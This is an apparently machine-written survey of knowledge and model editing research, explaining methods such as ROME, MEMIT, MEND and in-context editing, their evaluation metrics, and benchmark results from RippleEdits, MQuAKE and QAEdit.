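# Knowledge and model editing research at Association for Computational Linguistics venues

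## What model editing is and how the main methods work

Model editing is the practice of changing a chosen fact or behaviour in a trained language model without retraining it. *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, by Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), gives the example of a model whose training text ends early in 2019. When asked "Who is the prime minister of the UK?", the model answers Theresa May, although Boris Johnson took office that July. Researchers write such a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, here (United Kingdom, prime minister, Theresa May). An edit replaces the object and, ideally, leaves everything else the model has learned unchanged. Editing a fact, as in this example, is usually called knowledge editing.

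Retraining on corrected text would also fix the answer, but few can afford to do this for one fact. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) reports that training LLaMA, a language model from Meta, took 21 days on 2,048 graphics processors, cost more than $2.4 million, and emitted over 1,000 tons of carbon dioxide. Fine-tuning, a short burst of further training, costs far less, but it tends to overfit when done on a single example. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J this way. It gave the new answer every time but got nearly 90% of the questions about similar subjects wrong.

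Editing interests people who work on AI safety because it can change more than facts such as who heads a government. In *Editing Large Language Models*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) suggest that it could help suppress harmful output and erase private information. Meng and colleagues point out that the same tools can also insert misinformation.

### The part of the ACL venues

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) is the main scholarly society for research on computers and human language. It runs an annual meeting, also called ACL, and the conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP). It also publishes the journal TACL and the Findings volumes, which contain sound papers that were not part of the main conference programmes.

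De Cao, Aziz and Titov named knowledge editing and introduced its first set of measures in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (EMNLP 2021). Two groups had already tried similar approaches in 2020. Sinitsin and colleagues trained a model to be easy to edit later, and Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a model while limiting how far its parameters could move. De Cao and colleagues objected that neither approach protected the rest of the model's knowledge or carried the change over to rewordings of the question.

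A second paper at the same conference, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* by Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), supplied the picture of storage behind much of the later work. Almost all current language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers, where information moves from one token (a word or piece of a word) to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each token position separately. Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of the parameters. Leaving out small constant terms, one of them computes

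FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V

where x is the incoming vector, K and V are matrices of learned numbers, and f is a simple function that, in the model studied, sets negative values to zero. Each row of K works as a key. The better x matches a key, the more of the corresponding row of V, its value, enters the output.

Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and asked graduate students to read the 25 text openings that activated each key most. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every key, such as text about television shows or phrases that end in a time range. These patterns do not show that each fact has its own slot, because a typical input activated hundreds of keys per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every value in it. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025)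 still presents the key-value account as one interpretation of the layer.

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, by Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), appeared at ACL 2022 and used the key-value picture to find and alter individual facts. The survey by Yao and colleagues at EMNLP 2023 compared the leading methods under uniform conditions. Several of these methods came from machine-learning conferences outside the ACL: MEND and MEMIT from ICLR, ROME from NeurIPS and SERAC from ICML.

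### What counts as a successful edit

Yao and colleagues describe an edit as a pair (xₑ, yₑ), a question and the new answer to it. Write f for the original model and f′ for the edited one. Then the edit should achieve

f′(x) = yₑ if x is in I(xₑ, yₑ)

f′(x) = f(x) if x is in O(xₑ, yₑ)

I is the set of in-scope inputs, meaning the edited question and others closely related to it. O is the set of out-of-scope inputs, which are unrelated to the edit.

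Three measures follow from the definition. Reliability is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the edited question itself. Generalization is how often it does so when the question is reworded, such as "Who is the UK PM?" Locality is how often its answers to unrelated questions stay the same. The survey's formula for locality compares these answers with the original model's, so an unchanged wrong answer counts as a success. Some papers call reliability "efficacy" and locality "specificity".

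A locality score depends heavily on which unrelated questions the testers pick. Meng and colleagues found that questions drawn at random from a large pool reveal little of the damage, because an edit is most likely to affect similar subjects. They edited one model to say that Pierre Curie, a physicist, worked in medicine. When they made the same edit with two other methods, the model also placed the physicist Robert Millikan in medicine, an error that a question about Messi's football team would not have revealed.

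Yao and colleagues added a fourth measure, portability, which is how often the model uses the new fact correctly in related questions. They tested it with another name for the subject, with the relation reversed, and with questions that need one further step of reasoning. In their example of the last test, an edit changes the university that Watts Humphrey attended from Trinity College to the University of Michigan. The model should then answer Ann Arbor instead of Dublin when asked where Humphrey lived as a student.

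The formal definition does not quite cover this case, because it assigns the answer yₑ to every in-scope input. Here yₑ is the University of Michigan, but the correct answer is Ann Arbor. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) had defined the scope more broadly, as every input whose true answer the edit affects. Usage still varies, so two papers that report high generality may have tested different things. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, counts both rewordings and logical consequences under "generality".

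Yao and colleagues divide the methods by whether they alter the model's own parameters. Another survey, *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023), sorts them into three groups by how the new knowledge enters the model. The main designs fall into four families. Trained editors and locate-then-edit methods alter the parameters, which is called weight editing, while added memories and in-context editing leave the original parameters unchanged.

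### Trained editors

A trained editor is a second, smaller neural network that learns from many sample edits how to turn a requested correction into a change of weights. The editor of De Cao and colleagues takes as input the question, the model's present answer, the desired answer, and the gradient, which gives the direction in which ordinary fine-tuning would push each parameter. It uses these to scale the gradient in each part of a weight matrix, then adds a correction term to get the change it outputs for the original weights.

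During training, the editor has to make the new answer likely across several wordings while keeping the model's outputs on other inputs within a set margin of the originals. Whenever the editor succeeds on more than 90% of edits, the training procedure tightens the margin by multiplying it by 0.8. De Cao and colleagues put the limit on outputs because a tiny change in the parameters can change the model's answers to many questions. In one example, a question-answering model gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia. After the edit, it answered "Windhoek", even when the question was reworded, and its answers to other questions stayed the same.

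Size is the obstacle for this family. A weight matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns has 100 million entries, and a network that takes in and puts out that many numbers is impractical. MEND, the method of Mitchell and colleagues, gets around this with a fact about gradients: for a single token, the gradient of a layer's weight matrix is the product δuᵀ of two vectors, the layer's input u and the error signal δ at its output. (The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row.) MEND's networks need only those two vectors. They return an adjusted pair, ũ and δ̃, and the edited matrix is

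W′ = W − α·δ̃ũᵀ

with a learned step size α. For a longer text the products for the separate tokens are added up. Training takes less than a day on a single graphics processor, even for models with more than ten billion parameters, and each edit afterwards is quick. The price is a stock of sample edits to learn from and a new round of training for every model.

### Locate-then-edit methods

Locate-then-edit methods do without a trained editor. They look for the parameters that hold the fact and then change those directly.

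Dai and colleagues searched the feed-forward layers of BERT, a model that fills in blanks, for neurons tied to individual facts. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is __", they raised a neuron's activation in 20 steps from zero to its normal value and added up the effect on the probability of "Dublin". They repeated this with different wordings and kept the neurons that scored highly on most of them, about four per fact. Setting these neurons to zero cut the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. To rewrite a fact, the researchers subtracted the vector for the old answer from the neurons' value rows and added eight times the vector for the new one. The new answer became the model's top choice in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they altered random neurons. The selected neurons therefore hold something relevant to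 the fact, but changing them was an unreliable way to edit it.

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes a whole matrix in one feed-forward layer. Meng and colleagues chose where to edit using causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved every internal state. They then added random noise to the subject's tokens, which usually stopped the model from giving the correct answer, "Seattle". Finally, they repeated the noisy run, restoring one saved state at a time, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, raised it by 8.7 points. At that token, feed-forward layers contributed much more than attention did.

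The edit itself treats the layer's second weight matrix, W, as a table that maps keys to values. It has three steps.

1. Find the key k∗ that stands for the subject. The method feeds the model the subject's name after each of 50 short random passages, records the vector that enters W at the name's last token, and averages the results.
2. Find the value v∗ that stands for the new fact. Gradient descent searches for a vector that makes the model produce the new object when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty discourages changes to the way the model completes "[subject] is a", so that the Space Needle remains a tower wherever it stands. No weights change at this stage.
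3. Write the pair into the matrix.

The formula for the last step is

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ, with Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

W′ is the edited matrix. C is KKᵀ, where K now stands for the matrix whose columns are the keys already in use, and C⁻¹ is the inverse of C. The researchers estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text. Λ is a vector equal to the gap between the wanted output v∗ and the present output Wk∗, divided by a number that scales the change so that W′k∗ equals v∗ exactly. Among all the matrices that meet this condition, W′ fits the stored key-value pairs with the least total squared error.

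A two-dimensional example shows that some error can remain even after it is minimized. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged, and let k∗ = (1, 0) and v∗ = (0, 1). The current output for k∗ is (1, 0), so the gap is (−1, 1). The divisor is 1, so Λ = (−1, 1). The edited matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), and it affects three keys as follows:

| Key | Output before the edit | Output after the edit |
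|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The key (0, 1) is at right angles to the edited key, so its output stays the same. The key (0.6, 0.8) points partly in the same direction as the edited key, so its output shifts by 0.6Λ even though the edit was not meant to change it. In general, the output for any key k shifts by Λ multiplied by (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk. C⁻¹ reduces the change along directions that are common among existing keys, but the edit still affects any fact whose key makes this product nonzero.

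The damage from a single edit can be small. Meng and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL on other subjects that shared the edited subject's original object. The model ranked the correct object above the newly inserted one 78.1% of the time before editing and 75.4% after. The damage accumulates over many edits, a problem that AlphaEdit and other later methods address. ROME also edits facts in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" require separate edits.

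MEMIT extends the approach to thousands of facts at once. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, dropped the demand that each new pair fit exactly and looked for the matrix with the smallest total squared error over old and new pairs together. The change to a layer's matrix is then

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here K₁ contains the new keys as columns, R contains the difference between the desired and current output for each key, and C₀ serves the same purpose as C, multiplied by a weight that sets how much the old associations count relative to the new ones. MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers, the third to the eighth in GPT-J. It edits them in ascending order and recomputes the activations after each, because changing one layer alters the input to the next.

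Meng and colleagues tested MEMIT with 10,000 edits to GPT-J. It reached 96.7% reliability, and 89.7% on rewordings. Its accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6%, close to the unedited model's 27.0%. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, reached 21.0% reliability, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%.

### Added memory or parameters

Other methods store the correction next to the model. SERAC, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in the memory-based editing paper, consists of a list of edits in plain text, a classifier, and a small second language model. For each new question, the classifier estimates the probability that each stored edit applies. If the highest estimate is below one half, the original model answers. Otherwise, the second model answers using the question and the best-matching edit. Because the original model never changes, SERAC can work with a different one without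 further training. However, its answers to questions covered by an edit depend on the classifier matching the question to the edit and on the small model's ability to reason from that edit.

GRACE, by Hartvigsen and colleagues, attaches a table to one layer of the network. Each entry holds a key, a value and a radius. The key is the internal state that reaches the layer when the model processes the input to be corrected. The value is a replacement for the layer's output, trained with 100 steps of gradient descent so that the model gives the right answer. When a later input produces a state within the radius of a key, GRACE substitutes the stored value; otherwise the layer runs as usual. If a new edit falls close to an existing entry with the same answer, GRACE enlarges that entry's radius. If the answers differ, it shrinks the old radius and adds a new entry.

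A larger starting radius makes edits generalize further but also more likely to apply to unrelated inputs. How much a table can compress its edits depends on the task. A thousand question-answering edits to a small model needed only 137 keys, while 1,392 corrections to invented biographical sentences, each with its own replacement text, needed 1,341.

### In-context editing

In-context editing states the new fact in the prompt and relies on the model to follow it. The simplest version puts a statement such as "The president of the US is Joe Biden" before the question. *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, EMNLP 2023) reports that on GPT-J this worked for the edited question 99.7% of the time. It also affected questions about similar subjects, where the model preferred the correct answer to the inserted one only 37.9% of the time, down from 83.2%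 without the new fact in the prompt.

Their method, IKE, adds worked examples that show the model when to apply a new fact. Each example consists of a new fact, a question and the proper answer. "Copy" examples repeat the new fact's question, and "update" examples reword it. "Retain" examples ask about something unrelated, such as who founded Google after a new fact about Messi, and give the original answer. IKE picks the examples whose facts most resemble the one to be edited and places the closest last, next to the question. With 32 examples, the score on similar subjects rose to 77.0%, and generalization from 91.0% to 95.2%.

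The method needs no gradients, and Zheng and colleagues ran it on OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters. But it has to put the fact and its examples before every question it is meant to affect. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) aims to replace that long preamble with a much shorter prompt that has the same effect.

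## Controlled comparisons and tests of logical consequences

For their survey, Yao and colleagues applied nine editing methods, plus ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer, to T5-XL (three billion parameters) and GPT-J (six billion). They also tested three of the methods on two larger models. All four models are now several generations old, so the scores are out of date, but later researchers have put much of their effort into explaining the pattern in them.

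The facts came from two datasets, ZsRE and CounterFact. ZsRE consists of questions and answers. Its rewordings come from translating each question into another language and back, and its locality questions come from an unrelated collection. CounterFact consists of false statements to which a model initially assigns low probability, such as one that places the Louvre in Rome, and it tests locality on subjects similar to the edited one. The table gives percentages for GPT-J, on ZsRE unless the heading names CounterFact.

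| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Locality (CounterFact) | One-hop portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 54.70 | 49.20 | 37.24 | 1.02 | 1.34 |
| MEND | 98.15 | 97.66 | 97.39 | 93.75 | 11.34 |
| ROME | 99.18 | 94.90 | 99.19 | 93.61 | 50.91 |
| MEMIT | 99.23 | 87.16 | 99.62 | 97.17 | 52.74 |
| SERAC | 90.16 | 89.96 | 99.90 | 98.89 | 5.53 |
| T-Patcher | 97.12 | 94.95 | 96.24 | 8.37 | 3.10 |
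| IKE | 99.96 | 99.87 | 59.21 | 35.57 | 55.38 |

Most methods could insert a fact. The exceptions included two early methods that had worked on smaller models. The trained editor of De Cao and colleagues reached 6.6% reliability, and the knowledge neurons method of Dai and colleagues reached 11.3%. Locality depended heavily on the dataset. T-Patcher, which trains a new neuron in the last feed-forward layer for each mistake, changed few answers to unrelated questions in ZsRE but most answers about similar subjects in CounterFact.

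The methods differed much more on portability. For the one-hop questions, the researchers kept only follow-on facts that the unedited models ranked among their ten most likely answers, so a wrong answer is more likely to mean that the model failed to connect two facts than that it lacked one of them. SERAC fell from 90.16% on the edited question to 5.53% on portability. Yao and colleagues attribute this drop to its classifier and the second model that answers edited questions, which has only 162 million parameters.

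IKE, the in-context method, had low locality but did best on one-hop questions and, by a wide margin, on reversed ones. For example, after an edit that makes Babur the father of Nebaioth, the model should name Nebaioth when asked for Babur's son. IKE answered 92.96% of such questions correctly, ROME 46.42% and MEND none.

ROME and MEMIT performed poorly on OPT-13B because both formulas require the inverse of a matrix built from C, the summary of the existing keys, and this model's matrix had no inverse. ROME reached 99.34% reliability on GPT-NeoX-20B but only 22.23% on OPT-13B, where MEMIT reached 7.95%. A matrix has an inverse only if it sends no nonzero vector to zero. Suppose a layer has two-dimensional keys and every stored key is a multiple of (1, 0). Then C turns (0, 1) into (0, 0), and no matrix can turn (0, 0) back into (0, 1). An approximate least-squares solution for OPT-13B also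 gave poor results. IKE needs no such matrix and reached 69.97% reliability on the same model.

The researchers measured each of these scores after a single edit, then restored the original model. When they kept the edits instead, ROME's performance had deteriorated by the hundredth edit.

### RippleEdits

One-hop questions test only one kind of consequence of an edit. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, TACL 2024) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that covers six kinds. The paper's running example is an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

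| Criterion | Example question | Consistent answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Carminowe's sibling? | Prince, because the relation runs both ways |
| Compositionality I | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | Carminowe's profession is now among the answers |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe is now among them, because Prince founded the label |
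| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe is now among them |
| Preservation | Who is a sibling of Prince other than Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

Cohen and colleagues built the questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They first drew 2,000 recent facts, which Wikidata's editors had changed in the 250 days after July 2022; 1,000 random facts; and 1,000 facts about subjects whose Wikipedia pages were among the most viewed. These subsets add up to 4,000, although the abstract gives 5,000 edits. The researchers used the recent facts directly as edits. For the others, they replaced the object with another of the same type, for example changing the capital of France to London.

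For each of 54 relations, they then listed by hand which other relations depend on it and wrote a rule for working out the new answers. These rules and the links in Wikidata gave between 19 and 27 questions per edit, which they turned into English with templates. In a manual check of 200 questions, all made sense and 98.5% were grammatical.

The evaluation keeps an edit only if the model gives the new answer when asked directly, and a test question only if the model answered it correctly before the edit. For LLaMA-7B, 44% of the questions about recent facts and 87% of those about popular subjects remained after this filtering. Checking answers before the edit avoids penalizing a model for facts it never had, such as who Prince's mother was. But each method is also tested only on the edits it managed to make, so the scores overstate how often an attempted edit would work from start to finish.

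The researchers compared three weight-editing methods, MEND, ROME and MEMIT, with a one-sentence prompt: "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. This is simpler than IKE, as it includes no worked examples. On LLaMA-7B and popular subjects, the accuracies were:

| Criterion | ROME | "Imagine that" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 22.0 | 57.2 |
| Compositionality I | 37.4 | 85.1 |
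| Compositionality II | 16.2 | 67.6 |
| Subject aliasing | 100 | 100 |
| Preservation | 100 | 100 |
| Relation specificity | 20.6 | 78.0 |
| Average | 49.4 | 81.3 |

The averages understate the gap because ROME and the prompt both score 100% on two of the six criteria. Over the other four, ROME averages about 24% and the prompt about 72%. The preservation score is based on only 0.4 to 0.6 questions per edit, but it counts as much in the average as the scores based on compositional questions, which are far more numerous. On random facts, ROME scored 17.8% on preservation, while the prompt again scored 100%.

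The perfect aliasing scores are surprising because, in the survey, ROME scored only 37.42% on questions that used another name for the subject. The choice of model does not explain the gap, since ROME also scored above 90% on aliases when Cohen and colleagues applied it to GPT-J. The filter probably explains part of it, because it removes aliases that the model did not already recognise.

On GPT-NeoX with recent facts, ROME scored higher than the prompt, averaging 71.4% against 69.9%, largely because the prompt scored only 29.0% on Compositionality I. Logical generalization was also difficult for GPT-3, a much larger model with 175 billion parameters, which scored 31.0% for popular subjects with the same prompt. In a sample of 100 such questions, GPT-3 declined to answer 49, compared with 28 for LLaMA.

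Weight-editing methods also had different weaknesses. On GPT-2, averaged over the three subsets, MEND scored higher than ROME on logical generalization (39.1% against 26.5%) but much lower on both kinds of composition (17.0% and 13.6%, against about 38% for ROME).

Cohen and colleagues categorised 200 failures for each combination of method and model. With ROME on LLaMA, the model gave the old answer in 20.5% of failures, a non-answer such as "unknown" in 45%, and a wrong object or unrelated text in 34.5%. With the prompt, 71% were non-answers and 18% were wrong objects or unrelated text. The difference matters for safety work because an edit that leaves the model unsure of a consequence is easier to notice than one that makes it assert something new and false.

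### Chains of facts

*MQuAKE* (EMNLP 2023) focuses on questions that combine several facts. Zhong, Wu and colleagues sampled chains of two to four facts from Wikidata and discarded any that contained a fact GPT-J could not recall. They then changed one or more facts in each chain and had ChatGPT write three versions of a question about the whole chain. In one example, the creator of WALL-E changes from Andrew Stanton to James Watt, and the University of Glasgow moves to Beijing. Watt worked for that university, so when asked where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters, the model should now answer Beijing instead of Emeryville, where Pixar is based.

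The scoring is lenient because a model needs to answer only one of three versions of a question correctly. Even so, GPT-J's score fell from 40.5% before editing to 7.4% after edits with ROME and 7.0% after edits with MEMIT, although MEMIT had inserted 96.2% of the individual facts. Prompting the model to write out its reasoning raised ROME's score to 19.9%. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the methods hard-code an answer instead of integrating a fact.

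ROME's 7.4% seems hard to reconcile with its 50.91% on the survey's one-hop questions. MQuAKE's chains are longer and may contain up to four edits, but the scoring probably matters too. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* that researchers usually measure portability by teacher forcing, feeding the model the correct preceding tokens before scoring each token of the answer. This is easier than producing the whole answer unaided.

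Zhong and colleagues proposed an alternative, MeLLo, which keeps the edits in a searchable list outside the model. The model splits each question into smaller ones and drafts an answer to each. It then looks up the closest stored edit and replaces the draft if the two conflict. With GPT-J, MeLLo scored 38.9% when the list held the edits for one question, but 14.2% when it held those for all 3,000, because the search has to find every relevant edit in a longer list. In September 2024 the researchers corrected the 3,000-question subset to remove conflicts between edits, so older scores on it may not be comparable with newer ones.

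Hand-written rules limit how far such benchmarks can grow. In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) extracted rules automatically from the DBpedia database and used a language model to turn them into questions. They report a gap of up to 24 points between edited facts and their consequences. The largest gap came from fine-tuning GPT-2 Large, which scored 24.58 on the edited facts and 0.45 on their consequences, measured by word overlap with the right answer.

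Several features weaken this result. The tests used only GPT-2 models, and a direct score of 24.58 means that most edits had not worked. RippleEdits would have filtered those out. Some of the rules describe only tendencies, such as one that expects a woman's change of citizenship to change her husband's. The pattern also reversed with knowledge neurons, which scored 1.34 on edited facts and 14.26 on their supposed consequences. Since this method barely inserted the facts, it can hardly have spread them to their consequences, so the questions about consequences must partly measure what the model already knew.

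### Why edits fail to spread

One explanation is that a model does not store facts according to their logical relations. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, tested this by comparing gradients of P, the probability that the model gives a certain answer. For an edited fact x and a related fact y, with questions q and original answers a, they computed

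GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(aᵧ | qᵧ))

The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A high value suggests that the facts depend on the same parameters and that editing one will also change the other.

The researchers edited LLaMA-2-7B and GPT-2 XL with ROME and MEMIT and measured how well answers to related questions from RippleEdits changed. The correlation with GradSim reached 0.85 for one combination of model and editing method. It ranged from 0.63 to 0.82 for the proportion of correct answers. For the gain on the related fact divided by the gain on the edited fact, the correlation was near 0.1 or below in three of the four combinations. The rank correlations in those three were still 0.46 to 0.64, which suggests that a few extreme values distorted the result.

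Shared storage would also explain some mistakes. After an edit that changed Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syria, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". A statement and its denial had very similar gradients, so the edit made the new answer more likely in both, although the abstract links such failures to low similarity. When asked which language DiCaprio speaks, an edited model might again say "Syria". Edits in English also failed to carry over to Chinese in a bilingual model, where gradient similarities were close to zero. Qin and colleagues establish a correlation but not a cause, and they offer no remedy.

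*CLARE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) presents CLaRE, which compares activations because computing a full gradient for every fact takes a lot of computation. CLaRE records the model's internal state at the last token of the subject, in the deepest layer that earlier studies had tied to factual recall, and takes the cosine between the states for two facts. The paper uses "ripple effects" to mean unintended changes to other facts, not the changes that logic requires, so CLaRE predicts damage but not whether an edit will have its proper consequences.

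Baser and colleagues tested it on 1,000 pairs of facts for each of three models, with five editing methods. Its rank correlation with the measured change ranged from 0.70 to 0.92 and averaged 62.2% higher than GradSim's, and it ran 2.74 times as fast. They had chosen the pairs to cover a wide range of changes, which tends to produce higher correlations than a random sample would. They also mapped 11,427 facts and found that in GPT-J, Kate Winslet's citizenship overlapped strongly with 1,257 others, many of which no human would think to check. An editor could use such a map to choose which facts to protect, but they have not yet built it into an editing method.

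A different explanation concerns the order in which a model does its work. Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE* (EMNLP 2025, with the same first author as the survey), studied questions such as "The official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located is". They describe three stages:

1. Early layers work out the linking entity, France, at the end of the phrase that describes it.
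2. Middle layers carry "France" and "currency" to the last token of the question.
3. Later layers combine the two into the answer.

When the researchers replaced the internal representation of "France" at the last token with that of "China", the output changed accordingly in 85% of such cases in Llama-3-8B and 97% in Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing the relation, such as "currency" with "capital", worked only about 55% of the time, so the evidence for that part of the account is weaker.

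This order of processing would explain why editing one place is not enough. ROME edits an early layer, and the edit takes effect when the subject passes through that layer. If the edited fact is the second step of a chain, its subject emerges inside the model only after that layer, so the model uses the old fact. A method that edits late layers has trouble with the first step, which is already complete by then. Consistent with this explanation, ROME did worse in experiments when the edited fact came second, and WISE, which edits late layers, did worse when it came first.

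CaKE therefore trains the model to use the new fact at several depths. For an edit that makes a person Japanese, some of the training text states the fact plainly. Other items describe three people wearing different colours and ask for the citizenship of the one in green, or list countries by page number in a book and ask which page the person's country is on. CaKE then fine-tunes a small set of added parameters across all layers.

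On MQuAKE, Llama-3-8B answered 57.3% of the multi-hop questions correctly after CaKE, 17.6% after ROME and 27.6% after similar fine-tuning on the bare facts. Scores on four general benchmarks stayed within one point of the original model's. On the 70-billion-parameter version, CaKE's lead over plain fine-tuning was smaller, at 65.4% to 53.2%. The comparison does not show whether CaKE works for the reason given, because its training items are multi-step questions and the model may simply benefit from the practice. MeLLo, which was far ahead on GPT-J, answered only 16.1% correctly on Llama-3-8B, so the advantage of keeping facts outside the weights also depends on the model and the prompt.

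### From benchmark scores to use

Except for MeLLo, which works through smaller questions in writing, the methods in the CaKE study had to answer MQuAKE's questions without written reasoning. Ye and colleagues argue that this requirement accounts for much of the reported failure. They point out that an edit specifies the answer to one question, and countless different models could give that answer while answering every related question differently. Nothing in the edit selects the model that answers the related questions correctly. A model that can reason in several steps needs only to recall the new fact at the right moment and combine it with facts it has already learned.

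They edited Qwen3.5-9B with ROME, a 2022 method, and asked it multi-hop questions as a chatbot user would, with no special prompt. Another language model graded the replies. The edited model scored 65.8 out of 100 for agreement with the new facts, compared with 6.4 before editing. Most replies received either full marks (56.7%) or none (24.2%). In about 81% of the correct replies, the model worked through the intermediate fact in writing. However, in a conventional test of the same model, the inserted answer also wrongly appeared in its answers to 67% of questions about other properties of the subject.

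Controlled benchmarks remain the way to find out which of two methods handles a given consequence better, because both methods are tested with the same model, facts and scoring. Even so, the rankings can depend on small settings. Ye and colleagues reduced one step size in MEMIT from 0.5 to 0.01, and the method then outperformed a variant that other researchers had designed to stop edits from spilling over. Absolute scores are a poor guide to how often an edited model would be right in a deployed product, because they also depend on the model, questions and grader. ROME scored 7.4% on MQuAKE and 65.8 in the chat test, which differed in all three.

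## Tests under realistic use and after many edits

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (ACL 2025) tests how much the scoring alone matters by changing one part of it at a time. Its benchmark, QAEdit, has 19,249 questions from the popular collections Natural Questions (Google searches), TriviaQA and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Yang, Sun and colleagues asked each model the questions and used the correct answers to the ones it got wrong as edits, so the edits correct real errors, unlike those in CounterFact. One edit, for example, teaches the model that Grete Stern was married to Horacio Coppola.

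The researchers applied six methods to Llama-2-7B-chat, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, restoring the original model after each edit. The methods were MEND, MEMIT, GRACE, a repaired version of ROME, FT-M (a form of fine-tuning) and WISE, which keeps edits in a side memory and routes questions to it. The researchers did not test MEND on Llama-3-8B because it does not work with that model's architecture.

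Reliability on QAEdit averaged 95.6% with conventional scoring, but only 38.9% when the models generated their answers normally and another language model judged them. The same change cut the average from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, so harder questions explain little of the drop on QAEdit.

### Where the score goes

Conventional scoring makes the test easier in four ways. It presents the edited question without surrounding instructions, feeds the model the correct preceding tokens (teacher forcing), cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one, and gives partial credit for matching tokens. Yang and colleagues removed these aids step by step on 3,000 QAEdit questions. The table shows ROME's reliability on Llama-3-8B, in percent. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

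| Scoring | No task instructions | With task instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, token matching | 98.5 | 93.0 |
| Model generates its own tokens | 96.7 | 85.1 |
| Another model judges the answer | 95.4 | 78.3 |
| Edited model decides where to stop | 47.8 | 55.6 |

Without instructions, 47.6 of the 50.7 points lost come from where the answer stops. One question asks when April Fools' Day ends at noon, and the expected answer is "April 1st". The edited model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", which counts as correct only if the scorer cuts it off after two words. Other answers kept repeating the right name or continued with irrelevant facts.

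A model that keeps writing after it gives the new answer has still learned that answer, so this fault differs from a failed edit, although a user would see a wrong sentence either way. Editing may not be the only cause, since models without chat training often keep writing after answering a question. A simple instruction to answer the question raised ROME's final score by almost eight points.

The instruction had the opposite effect on GRACE. Its reliability fell from 99.8% to 41.2% even with teacher forcing, and to zero under the most realistic scoring. The extra words probably move the model's internal state too far from the stored keys.

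Locality scores have a similar problem. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, tested an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 2,000 of ZsRE's locality questions. Its own answers agreed with the reference answers only about a third of the time. On those questions, it scored 40.6% under token matching with teacher forcing. On the questions where it disagreed, it still scored 37.6%, because a model that has just received "Massachusetts" is likely to continue with "Institute of Technology" whatever the question. They recommend comparing the model's output probabilities before and after the edit, without using a reference answer.

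Yang and colleagues tested trained editors, weight editing and added memories. They did not test in-context editing, which they acknowledge might do better on such questions, so their results do not cover editing as a whole.

### A thousand edits in a row

A deployed model would need constant corrections, and each would have to leave the earlier ones intact. In the 2023 survey, ROME still worked after 10 successive edits but not after 100. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 QAEdit edits in sequence without undoing any. The table gives percentages under realistic scoring, averaged over the models.

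| Method | Reliability | Locality |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 40.5 | 9.3 |
| WISE | 10.9 | 9.7 |
| GRACE | 1.8 | 100 |
| ROME (repaired) | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| MEMIT | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| MEND | 0.0 | 0.0 |

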